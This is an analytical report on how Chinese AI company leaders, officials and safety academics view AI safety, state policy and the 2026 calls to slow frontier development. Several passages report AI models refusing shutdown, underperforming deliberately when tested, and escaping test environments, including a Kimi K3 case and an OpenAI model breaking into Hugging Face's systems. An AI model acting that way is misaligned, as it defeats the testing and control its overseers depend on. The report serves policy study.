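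The companies could have reasons other than guilt for staying silent. The US Treasury Secretary had threatened sanctions, and three of the four companies are publicly traded, so a false denial could bring lawsuits. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin that neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, so even an honest company might struggle to say exactly what it was denying.

Western companies don't agree about this either. In July, Nvidia published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, asking policymakers not to confuse distillation with unauthorised taking of data. These firms would be more receptive than Anthropic or OpenAI to a Chinese executive looking for American partners. But Anthropic and OpenAI, the two angriest labs, have some of the most useful safety knowledge, such as how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

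### Where their staff have met Western researchers

Concordia AI held two workshops on open weights in 2026. The first was in Paris, at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. It co-hosted the second with FAR.AI, an American safety research group, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Tse and colleagues thank the participants in both workshops for their input but don't name them or their employers.

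Three Zhipu staff contributed to the framework that came out of these discussions, but the acknowledgements don't show whether they attended. They do show that Stephen Casper, an American researcher who studies how people tamper with open models, gave feedback on a document that Zhipu co-wrote. This is contact on safety standards, though with an academic rather than a rival lab.

Even a full attendance list would not show where companies stand, because an engineer may go to a workshop to learn, to meet future employers or to report back on what critics are planning. A company takes a position only if it acts on the discussion or signs something at the end.

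The peer review of R1 went further than a workshop because it gave outsiders new information. In response to questions from *Nature*'s referees, DeepSeek added details about its training data and the model's safety. This was ordinary scientific publishing and needed no summit or treaty, and American export rules generally don't restrict publicly available research. Any of the six companies could submit its next model to the same process.

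### Do they want cooperation, or have they little to gain?

One explanation for the thin record on safety is that the leaders would like to cooperate but trade restrictions leave little room for it. Plenty of resentment supports this. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the Shanghai conference in July, found that export controls and entity listings were the main grievance, according to Asia Society Policy Institute's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Baidu's history also fits this explanation. In 2018 it became the first Chinese company to join the Partnership on AI, an American-led group on responsible AI whose founders included Google and Microsoft. It left in 2020, as relations between China and the United States worsened.

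The restrictions affect trade most, however. They stop Zhipu from buying chips but not from publishing a safety framework or answering a survey, so they are a poor excuse for publishing nothing. They could interfere with private technical work, and they are a fair excuse for not sharing secret tests. If an American lab gave Zhipu its unpublished methods for testing whether a model can help build a weapon, the lab's lawyers would have to ask whether that counted as an export.

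The companies' records also suggest that restrictions are not the main obstacle, because the most restricted start-up has done the most. According to The Wire China, Zhipu was the first Chinese AI unicorn on the entity list. It co-wrote its framework and answered the Future of Life Institute's survey after the listing, while DeepSeek did neither.

The other explanation is that companies in second place gain little from safety talks. Tang, Lin and Tsai have all said that China is behind. A company trying to catch up has few engineers to spare and may suspect that the leader's proposed rules are meant to keep it in second place.

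Whether a limit on AI development helps a company in second place depends on the rule. Suppose an American lab is a year ahead of a Chinese one. If everyone freezes development today, the American lab stays a year ahead. If everyone instead agrees to stop at a fixed level of ability, the American lab has to wait once it gets there, and the Chinese lab catches up a year later. A company in second place should therefore dislike a freeze and rather like a ceiling. The call that Zhang Peng signed is a ceiling, since it would let Zhipu keep improving its models until they approached superintelligence. His signature may be entirely sincere, but the call also serves Zhipu's interests.

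The US and Chinese governments have had a similar argument. Someone who worked on the issue under President Biden recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave American proposals for AI talks "a cold shoulder", partly because of export controls. It later agreed to talk with the controls still in force, which shows that controls can hinder talks without preventing them. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will take safety talks seriously only if it faces more pressure over chips. Neither account settles what company heads want, because they have less freedom than governments and different incentives.

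The two governments' new dialogue on AI could provide better evidence. They agreed in May 2026 to set it up, after a two-year freeze, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. If it gives companies a legal way to compare safety tests, leaders held back by trade restrictions would probably take it up quickly and send people who can make commitments, while leaders who see nothing to gain would stay away or send junior staff.

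Companies' replies to past invitations would also help. The organisers of the Seoul commitments know which Chinese companies they approached and how each replied. If a company refused and cited lawyers or sanctions, that would support the first explanation. If it cited cost or bad timing, that would support the second.

Another useful test would be a company taking the lead while the restrictions stay the same. Something like this has happened once, on a small scale. In August 2026, while Zhipu was still on the entity list, its GLM-5.3 beat the best American models on one hacking test, and the company briefly withheld the weights. Zhipu also co-wrote its framework that year. This fits the idea that companies take safety more seriously as they approach the front. But Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, when it was much further behind, so being behind can't be the whole explanation.

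## How closely do the statements follow state policy?

The six leaders mostly agree with the Chinese government about open models and practical uses of AI. But some of them took their positions before officials used similar words, and others have said or done things that don't fit the official line. The government is now more explicit about loss of control than most of the leaders. The state has several ways to influence what company heads say in public, though there is little direct evidence that officials have told any of them what to say about safety.

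### What the government has said

Chinese regulators first described a loss-of-control scenario in September 2024, in the AI Safety Governance Framework. A national standards committee, TC260, prepared the framework at the direction of the internet regulator. The framework advises companies and sets no penalties. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, traces how the official language grew stronger over the next two years.

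| Date | Document or speech | What it contains on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | A future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | A general call for risk assessment, testing and emergency response |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | A sudden "leap" in intelligence could come first; "preventing loss of control" becomes a principle |
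| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | "Operational loss of control" is a security risk; users should keep the final decision |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping's speech at WAIC | AI must stay under human control |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | AI that improves itself may outrun human foresight and control |
| November 2026 | Essay in the party journal *Qiushi* | Frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints; human survival could be at stake |

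China released the 2025 action plan at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. Only one of its 13 points is mainly about safety. Most of the others are about spreading AI through shared infrastructure, open innovation and help for poorer countries.

Xi Jinping attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference for the first time on 17 July 2026. He had sent a letter to the first conference in 2018 and proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, according to 新华社's *习近平主席出席2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式并发表主旨讲话侧记* (2026). In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he asked "How to get along with thinking machines?", encouraged open source, and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control".

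Two months later, on 14 September, TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which repeats Xi's demand for human control and describes things that models have reportedly done already. Some refused to shut down when a user told them to. Some deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested, and others broke out of a test environment into real computer systems to improve their scores. The committee also calls for research into shared rules for what it explicitly calls catastrophic risk.

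But the same document makes AI innovation the "first task" (第一要务). It also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off China's supply of chips and software. The term *anquan* covers both this supply risk and the risk of machines that refuse to shut down, so an executive who endorses the framework could be thinking only of the first.

The strongest warning so far appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), published under the name Qing Yuan (青原), argues that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop unexpected goals and might even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Other readers may see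 it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing Yuan gives more space to unequal access, slow international rule-making and American export controls, and doesn't call for slower development. The essay recommends that countries build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief. Loss of control is not on that list, so a government that followed this advice would address the essay's worst danger later.

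These documents make political caution a less plausible excuse for the leaders' silence. A company head who worried about loss of control in 2023 might have thought the subject politically awkward, but by late 2024 he could have quoted the regulator on it. He might still have hesitated to say that his own product could be dangerous, though for commercial reasons as much as political ones.

#### The phrases that recur

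Officials repeat a small set of phrases, and some of them reveal much more about a speaker than others.

- **Balancing development and safety** (统筹发展和安全) can support a new rule or oppose one. Almost everyone in the industry wants some of each, so the phrase doesn't reveal how much development a speaker would give up for safety.
- **Open and inclusive AI, for good and for all** covers open models, training for poorer countries and opposition to American restrictions.
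- **Secure and controllable** (安全可控) has the familiar problem of *anquan*. The official English text of Xi's speech has "secure and controllable" in one place and "safe, secure and controllable" in another.
- **Always under human control** is the phrase most relevant to catastrophic risk. It appears in Xi's speech, Framework 3.0 and the *Qiushi* essay.
- **Opposing the overstretching of national security** is mainly a complaint about measures such as American chip controls. Xi used it right after his remarks on human control.

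### How the state can influence what leaders say

The Chinese state licenses the leaders' products, invests in some of their companies and decides who meets the president. The evidence for these forms of influence varies.

| Channel | What the evidence supports | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Model approvals | Companies must register public chatbots and pass a security assessment | That a regulator has delayed a model because of a leader's remarks |
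| Meetings with Xi | Liang Wenfeng and Jack Ma attended his meeting with private business leaders in February 2025 | That he told either of them what to say about AI |
| State investment | State funds or other government bodies own shares in DeepSeek and Zhipu and have put money into 01.AI | That they used their shares to influence public statements |
| Publicity | Reuters reported that DeepSeek needed approval to engage with the media | What officials would allow or forbid its founder to say |
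| Travel | The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that officials had advised AI leaders to avoid the United States | How many of the six leaders received or followed the advice |

The approval system and the investments are the best documented. The reports about travel and publicity are plausible, but they rely on unnamed sources and are not specifically about safety.

Approvals probably give the state much more influence over a company than investment does, because a regulator can keep a product off the Chinese market. In DeepSeek's 2026 funding round, a national AI fund put in 1 billion yuan of a total of more than 50 billion, according to 腾讯科技. Liang put in 20 billion and Tencent 10 billion, so the fund's stake is too small to outvote either of them. The fund's investment may still reassure other officials that DeepSeek is a national asset, and Liang would have reason to protect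 that impression.

The state can also restrict what companies send abroad. China introduced new AI export controls in 2026, and Wagner and Lindblad concluded in October that the controls were "not the end of open weight". But a company that depends on foreign users of its open models now has another reason to stay on good terms with officials.

An executive who knows that his next model needs approval can work out which remarks might cause trouble without being told. Outsiders cannot tell from his caution whether he received an instruction, guessed at one, or never wanted to speak.

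### The September 2026 call to slow down

The clearest test of how closely Chinese company leaders' statements follow state policy came on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that leading labs must slow the improvement of their models. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would take similar steps. These statements gave other major AI companies, including those in China, a reason to say whether they agreed.

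#### What Amodei proposed

Amodei set out three steps. AI companies would first accept safety assessments by outsiders. The leading companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards, and finally governments with different political systems would coordinate. The Chinese news site Guancha describes the plan in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), noting that it requires strict verification of any agreement with China and that the slowdown should preserve the lead of the United States and its allies in the near term.

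Amodei also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. The Associated Press article *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes him saying that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world, but also that pacing AI development globally would need China's cooperation.

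The chip controls in Amodei's essay are part of his case for a slowdown. If American labs were a year ahead and halved their pace while Chinese labs kept going at full speed, the lead would disappear in two years. If Americans will slow down only as far as they can without losing their lead, holding China back further lets them slow down more. Amodei can defend this as the only slowdown Washington would accept, but a Chinese executive would see a plan that makes everyone else safer by keeping his company short of chips.

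#### How the ministries replied

China's Ministry of Commerce called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Stan points out that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as American policy. President Trump had rejected a slowdown the day before the ministry's remarks appeared in the *Global Times*, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

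Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded on 14 September that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would hamper global governance and that countries should promote "open and inclusive" AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). On 15 September he said it was important to strengthen safeguards promptly to prevent AI from "getting out of control". PTI's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework Amid Rising Concerns* (2026) adds that he wanted the United Nations to play the main role.

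Guo's first question was about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would endanger the United States, and the second was about experts' fears of the technology itself. Because the questions differed, the two answers do not show that Beijing softened overnight. Across both, Guo rejected containment and accepted that loss of control is a real danger. TC260 released Framework 3.0, with its warning about self-improving AI, on the day of Guo's first answer. Wagner and Lindblad had reported four days earlier that China's AI regulator was flagging loss of control and biological risks, so the government's concern was not a response to Amodei.

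Guancha also quotes Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, as saying that China opposed attempts to smear it. She said this on 11 September, the day before the essay came out, so she can't have been replying to Amodei.

State media mostly attacked Amodei's motives. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) quotes analysts who said the leading companies wanted to turn a temporary lead into permanent rules. It also noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had signed enormous contracts for computing power. Those plans and contracts are a fair reason to doubt that Anthropic would slow down by itself, but they don't show that a slowdown would be a bad idea.

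Hu Xijin, a former editor of the *Global Times*, was more willing to acknowledge the danger. *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (胡, 2026) reports that some people in Chinese technology circles had agreed with Amodei's reasoning. Hu said he respected them and believed Amodei did want to reduce the risk, but that Amodei also wanted to put China's AI in a cage. Hu didn't name the sympathisers, but his remark means that some people in China were openly taking the slowdown seriously while the ministries were attacking the plan.

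#### What the company leaders said

The coverage of the call quotes no direct reply from any of the six companies' leaders, and the published accounts of Eddie Wu's keynote ten days later contain none either. This is weak evidence that none of them replied, especially for Robin Li, Liang and Yan Junjie, because a leader may have answered in a company meeting or on social media without the press reporting it.

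On 10 September, two days before the call, Kai-Fu Lee said at an investment fair that AI cannot bear responsibility, according to IT之家's *李开复：AI 没有办法承担责任* (2026). He was talking about how companies should manage AI that carries out tasks and helps with decisions, not about how fast anyone should develop it.

Zhipu did make an announcement that weekend. On 13 September it said it was raising about $5 billion and would spend roughly 60% of it on its next GLM model, computing power and a system for "fully self-training" models. In this system, the previous GLM builds the environment in which the next one trains, and the models produce their own data and improve the infrastructure they run on. 第一财经's *港股大模型双雄大跌，新融资与海外巨头“减速”信号冲击* (2026) describes this as a closed loop of recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei had just named in his essay as a reason to slow down.

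A $5 billion share and bond sale takes more than a day to arrange, so the announcement was not an answer to Amodei. The sale helps explain why Zhipu's leaders might have preferred not to comment, because they were asking investors to pay for self-improving AI while three of the industry's most famous people were calling for caution. Zhipu's shares fell by more than 10% at one point the next day.

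At a recent results briefing, Tang Jie said the core problem was whether a model could judge for itself when to stop training and when to correct its own errors. Officials want people to keep the power to make those decisions. The two aims are compatible if a person can also stop the model, but Tang's remark, as reported, was about what the model can do.

On 14 September, 凤凰AI研究院's *AI加速与减速之争* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and Zhipu showed no sign of slowing down. Two days was too short to judge either them or the American companies that had endorsed slowing down.

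The leaders may have stayed silent out of obedience, but they had other good reasons to. Amodei had tied the slowdown to chip controls, so a Chinese executive who agreed in public would have seemed to support sanctions against his own company. Disagreeing would only have repeated what the ministries had already said, and might have annoyed foreign customers who shared Amodei's fears. A proposal to slow down without the chip controls would better test what the leaders think about slowing down.

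#### Xu Zhijun's answer

Xu Zhijun, a rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, did answer the question, though Huawei is not one of the six companies. He said that people in China probably feel the risk of AI much less than Americans in the industry do. In his view, Chinese developers should first catch up, because only a developer with very advanced models can sense the danger, and they would then reach the same judgement as the leading American companies. 快科技 published his remarks on 8 October in *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026) without saying where he made them.

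Xu's answer differs from the official replies. He did not accuse anyone of seeking hegemony, and he expected Chinese companies to agree with the Americans eventually. But he also wanted to balance developing AI with controlling its risks, which is close to a stock official phrase.

Xu's argument makes some sense. Engineers learn a lot from handling a powerful system, and a company two years behind may have nothing dangerous enough to study. The argument could also explain why so few of the six leaders talk about loss of control. If Xu is right, the others haven't yet seen what worries Amodei, and are not hiding their fears or following orders.

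But his plan has the same weakness as Robin Li's advice that regulators should stay half a step back: the first serious accident may come before anyone has learned the lesson. Chinese developers could also learn from other people's results, as TC260 did when it listed models that had deceived their testers. They already have evidence from a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which in August 2026 got around the restrictions of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times.

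Xu has a commercial interest too. Huawei makes AI chips that Chinese companies buy because they can't get enough American ones, so it earns more when those companies hurry. He may well believe what he said, but he would have had good reason to say it even if he didn't.

Some government advisers also reject a slowdown. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said in December that "development is paramount".

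### Which statements followed, preceded or departed from the official line?

If a company leader said something before officials did, he can't have been copying their announcement, although he may have heard their position in private. If he contradicted officials, they either didn't give him instructions or didn't enforce them.

| What the leader or company said or did | Nearest official position | Group |
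|---|---|---|
| All six companies signed the Chinese industry commitments (December 2024) | Framework 1.0 (September 2024) | Followed |
| Kai-Fu Lee said AI cannot bear responsibility (September 2026) | Users of agents should keep the final decision (May 2026) | Followed |
| Joe Tsai urged Europe to build on open models (October 2026) | Xi encouraged open source (July 2026) | Followed, but Alibaba had released open models since 2023 |
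| Robin Li urged companies to focus on applications (2023) | The government adopted the "AI Plus" slogan for spreading AI through the economy (2024) | Preceded |
| Eddie Wu asked how people would coexist with a superior intelligence (September 2025) | Xi asked how to get along with thinking machines (July 2026) | Preceded |
| Tang Jie said stronger models need firmer safety limits (11 July 2026) | Xi called for AI to stay under human control (17 July 2026) | Preceded the speech, but not the frameworks |
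| Robin Li called open source an "IQ tax" (July 2024) | The 2021 five-year plan supported open source | Departed |
| Eddie Wu welcomed self-improving AI (September 2025) | Framework 2.0 treated a sudden leap in intelligence as a danger (September 2025) | Departed |
| Zhang Peng signed the call to prohibit superintelligence (October 2025) | None of the frameworks calls for a prohibition | Departed |
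| Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed (November 2026) | Xi encouraged open source (July 2026) | Departed in practice |

How the statements are grouped depends on which official statement they are compared with. Tang's letter to staff came six days before Xi's speech but almost two years after Framework 1.0. Tang may have known what Xi would say, or he may have drawn on the frameworks, the work of safety researchers or his own experience.

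Tang's letter also went further than the official phrases. According to 每日经济新闻's *两家大模型公司“前后脚”发布内部信* (2026), he promised resources on a scale of 10 billion for mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity to explain its decisions. If he meant yuan, that is nearly five times what Zhipu spent on all its research and development in the first half of 2026. The reported passages include no deadline, so nobody can yet say whether Zhipu is keeping the promise. Still, if he had only wanted to please officials, he could have repeated a phrase about safety without naming such a large sum.

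In the same letter, Tang said he wanted models to rewrite their own code inside a secure test environment, so that their progress would no longer depend on how fast human engineers work. Two months later, TC260 described that kind of self-acceleration as a reason for vigilance. The framework doesn't forbid it, so Zhipu is not breaking a rule. But the company and the regulator see the same technical trend very differently, even though both say safety matters.

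Robin Li's "IQ tax" remark is the best evidence that leaders had room to disagree, because he made it at WAIC, the government's own AI showcase. Zhang Peng's signature did Zhipu no obvious harm, since the company listed its shares in Hong Kong within three months. Chen Deli's warning in Wuzhen about AI and jobs showed that even a gloomy forecast was acceptable at an official event.

All these departures were on subjects where the government had no single firm demand. Officials supported open source but didn't require every company to release its best model, and they worried about self-improvement but didn't ban it. No leader in the table defended American chip controls or criticised Xi's plans for global governance. Leaders may have real freedom to depart from state policy on technical and commercial questions, but much less on foreign policy.

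### Why agreement doesn't prove direction

Yan Junjie's 2025 WAIC keynote shows how hard it is to tell whether a company leader is following state policy or just happens to agree with it. Yan said that no single company or small group would control AI. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Yan may have tailored his speech to the occasion, but any founder competing with much larger companies would welcome a market with room for many firms.

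The government and the companies often want the same things for different reasons. When foreign developers build on Chinese models, the government gains influence and the companies gain users. Both also suffer from the shortage of chips. They would therefore agree about open models and export controls even without coordinating.

Companies can influence the government too. Baidu has helped lead work on standards for large models since 2023. TC260 prepared Framework 3.0 with research institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). When an executive's statements later resemble the framework, he may be repeating something his own engineers suggested to the committee.

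Broad phrases are especially poor evidence that an executive is following state instructions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of executives who follow instructions would praise openness, and 80% of those who speak freely would too. If a particular executive is initially 50% likely to be following instructions, hearing him praise openness raises that probability only to about 54%.

A rarer phrase would be more informative. Suppose 30% of instructed executives would complain about "overstretching the national security concept", but only 3% of the others would use that phrase. Hearing it would raise the chance that an executive was instructed from 50% to about 91%. None of the six leaders uses it in the remarks discussed so far, including those of Tsai and Liang on American chip restrictions. That counts slightly against officials giving them a script, though an official could ask for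 a message without dictating the words.

Better evidence of state direction would be several leaders changing their position at the same time, without a commercial reason, shortly after the government changed its own. Such a case may arise soon. According to jacquesthibs, Trump said on 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, that the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. If Beijing now begins to promote shared limits with the United States, and leaders who have never discussed such limits all endorse them within a few weeks, state direction will be a much more likely explanation than it is for their praise of open models.

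## How do their views compare with those of Chinese safety academics?

Chinese academics who work on AI safety talk about catastrophic risk much more directly than the six company leaders do, but they disagree about how to respond. In September 2026 Zhang Hongjiang, the computer scientist who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), said that national interests must yield when humanity's survival is at risk. On 2 December Gao Wen, who runs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI, said that "development is paramount".

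### What the academics disagree about

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, gives the starkest warning. At WAIC in July 2024, he said people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). He thought the destruction could come from the machines or from malicious people using them.

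Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that advanced AI might cause human extinction. That year he also signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He directs a Beijing institute that tests Chinese models for safety.

Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, advises China's cabinet and focuses on rules. In 2021 he chaired an advisory body to the science ministry that published ethical norms for AI, including a call to always keep AI under human control. Xi Jinping used almost the same words at WAIC five years later. Academics advising the government therefore raised the idea before Xi did, although an executive who talks about human control today may sound as if he is quoting Xi.

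Zhou Bowen and Huang Tiejun run two of China's main state-backed AI laboratories, and both want more work on safety. Zhou directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose staff do some of China's best work on testing for dangerous abilities. He proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and ability should improve equally, so that a graph of safety against ability rises at 45 degrees. This is hard to apply because nobody has a common scale for the two. A laboratory could make the line steeper without making its model any safer, simply by doubling the points it awards for each harmful request the model refuses.

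Huang, a Peking University professor who chairs BAAI, has moved between two positions. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but in 2025 he said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI*, an essay on three Chinese scientists, points out that a pause would interrupt AI development, even if it would not quite blunt the spear. It adds that BAAI, Huang's own laboratory, has produced little of the safety research that would serve as a shield.

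Even "loss of control" can mean different things. Zhang Bo, the senior Tsinghua scientist who raised alignment at the AGI-Next summit, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks are unreliable and hard to explain, and he then dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons. Yao is worried about something more powerful than humanity, so an executive who agreed with Zhang Bo's remark would not be endorsing Yao's view.

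Zhang Hongjiang's warning is notable because of his business background. He was chief technology officer of Microsoft's research and development group in the Asia-Pacific region, ran the software company Kingsoft, and is now an investment partner at Source Code Capital. In Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026), he says developers should put more effort into testing models than into making them more capable. He was alarmed by an OpenAI model that got out of a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems. He said the model was not designed with malicious intent but could plan its own behaviour without recognising the risk.

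He doesn't trust countries or companies to restrain themselves, and wants supervision across borders. He said this would be harder than nuclear inspection because satellites and earthquake sensors can detect nuclear facilities and tests, but a model is software and leaves no such traces. A few states also control most nuclear testing, while companies all over the world are developing AI for profit.

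Other Chinese experts think the excitement about AI has gone too far. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* names Peking University professor Mei Hong among those who have warned of excessive hype about large language models. Robin Li's doubts about AGI put him closer to this group than to the safety academics.

### What Gao Wen said in Hong Kong

At a forum that Tsinghua held with universities in Hong Kong and Singapore, Gao said China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another", according to Faisal, citing a *South China Morning Post* report of 3 December. Two days before the forum, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had published essays on the pace of AI, in which they said their companies had slowed some of their own work. In its report on the forum, the Chinese state news site 新华网 quoted university leaders and Hong Kong's justice secretary but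 not Gao.

Gao would, however, restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, as Kanchwala (2026) also reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the *Post*. Many people who worry about loss of control worry about exactly those systems, so although Gao is further from Yao than the headlines suggest, he is not at the opposite extreme.

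Xue, who moderated the panel, identified the difficulty with this exception by saying that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when one will cross the limits they have set. Gao's approach requires someone to pick out the dangerous systems and leave the others alone. If Xue is right, nobody can be sure which systems are dangerous until one has done something it shouldn't, so a rule that covers only dangerous systems would be applied too late.

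Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, told the forum that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. He recommended civil aviation as a model because airlines and manufacturers follow strict safety rules and still innovate. He also wanted to make companies report accidents. But regulators must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, regardless of demand. An aviation-style system for AI would therefore let regulators hold models back, which was one of the proposals Anthropic's chief executive had just made.

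The panel spent much of its time on recursive self-improvement, and the speakers agreed that the industry was already dealing with it. Gao, Gong and the others also saw room for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. Gong suggested that the two governments start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each must report to the other.

### What the IDAIS statements ask for

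Yao is one of the main organisers of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which have produced the strongest joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists. In the first statement, signed near Oxford in October 2023, the scientists said that coordinated global action was critical to stop uncontrolled AI development from posing unacceptable risks to humanity. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

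The second statement, signed in Beijing in March 2024, set out red lines for AI. No system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive its developers. In the London statement of April 2026, which dealt with biology, the scientists warned that AI was reducing the expertise needed to misuse pathogens, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

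The red line on self-improvement is the most awkward for Chinese companies. Alibaba says that Qwen3.8-Max went through 33 cycles of fully automated improvement. Someone at Alibaba presumably approved the experiment before it began, which would keep it within the red line if one approval can cover all 33 cycles. But if a person has to approve each new version, the experiment crossed the line as many as 32 times. The scientists' statement leaves both interpretations open. Alibaba's leaders are not known to have signed it, so crossing the line would not have broken a promise.

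#### Do signatories bring these ideas into companies?

Several Chinese signatories have company ties. Tang Jie is a Tsinghua professor and Zhipu's chief scientist, Zhang Ya-Qin used to be president of Baidu, and Zhang Hongjiang invests in technology companies.

Zhang Ya-Qin's signature is weak evidence of Baidu's views. He left the company in 2019, more than three years before it released Ernie Bot, and then moved to Tsinghua. He was later a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, which scientists from many countries wrote after the first global AI summit. He signed as a scholar with no power over Baidu's models, though he could still influence former colleagues.

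Tang's case is much less clear. According to ChinaTalk, he told the AGI-Next audience that he had been at Tsinghua for about 20 years and that the university had strongly supported Zhipu's founding. He therefore didn't leave academia to join a company, and may not separate his two jobs sharply.

Zhipu has done more on safety than the other start-ups, as one would expect if Tang had brought the scientists' ideas to the company. But it might have done the same to reassure foreign customers, and other people at Zhipu may be responsible.

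There is also evidence that the ideas have had limited influence inside the firm. Zhipu has not published thresholds for its own models, and it is raising money for a "fully self-training" system. Such a system would stay within the Beijing red line if people had to approve each new model. Zhipu could settle the question by saying who gives that approval. Tang does not sit on the board, so it is unclear whether he could stop a release that crossed a line he had endorsed.

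Safety academics' ideas can also reach companies without anyone signing a statement. Yao runs an elite undergraduate programme whose graduates have gone on to some of China's leading AI start-ups. Students who heard his warnings may later train models, though they may remember the technical teaching better.

### How CnAISDA came about

Academics and former officials, not companies, did most of the work of creating the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). After Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at the first global AI summit in November 2023, which China attended, a group of Chinese experts wanted a Chinese counterpart. Several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea at a BAAI conference in June 2024, and the following month the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety.

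Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete for the role. At the United Nations in September, Zeng showed a slide that named a Chinese network for AI development and safety research. The network appeared in February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris summit. Its main public advocate was Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who leads a security research centre at Tsinghua.

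Singer and colleagues argue that forming a network spared the government from choosing one institution over the others. The network brings together universities, government-backed laboratories and research bodies under the industry ministry. Its name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese.

CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and it did not test models, although some of its members did. Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff.

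The kinds of CnAISDA members that Singer and colleagues describe do not include companies. The document CnAISDA presented in Paris mentions companies only as one of many groups that should cooperate, along with governments and scientists. Companies have a more direct link to the network through the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a CnAISDA member that also helps run the industry alliance. The alliance's revised commitments were published under CnAISDA's name.

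Tsinghua University also links CnAISDA to Zhipu. CnAISDA's listed address and telephone number are at the university, which held a small stake in Zhipu when the company went public. If CnAISDA began testing Chinese models, it would need to explain how it would treat a company that its host university partly owned.

### The World Internet Conference report

Academics and companies did work together on the World Internet Conference's report, which came out in November 2026. Zeng led it with Qiao Qian of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The contributors include three people from Alibaba Cloud, two from Ant Group (Alibaba's financial affiliate), two from MiniMax and one from Baidu. No one from Zhipu, DeepSeek or 01.AI is listed.

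A contributor may have written a passage or only commented on a draft. The report also carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the position of any person or institution. It is therefore weaker evidence of Alibaba's views than a pledge signed by the company would be.

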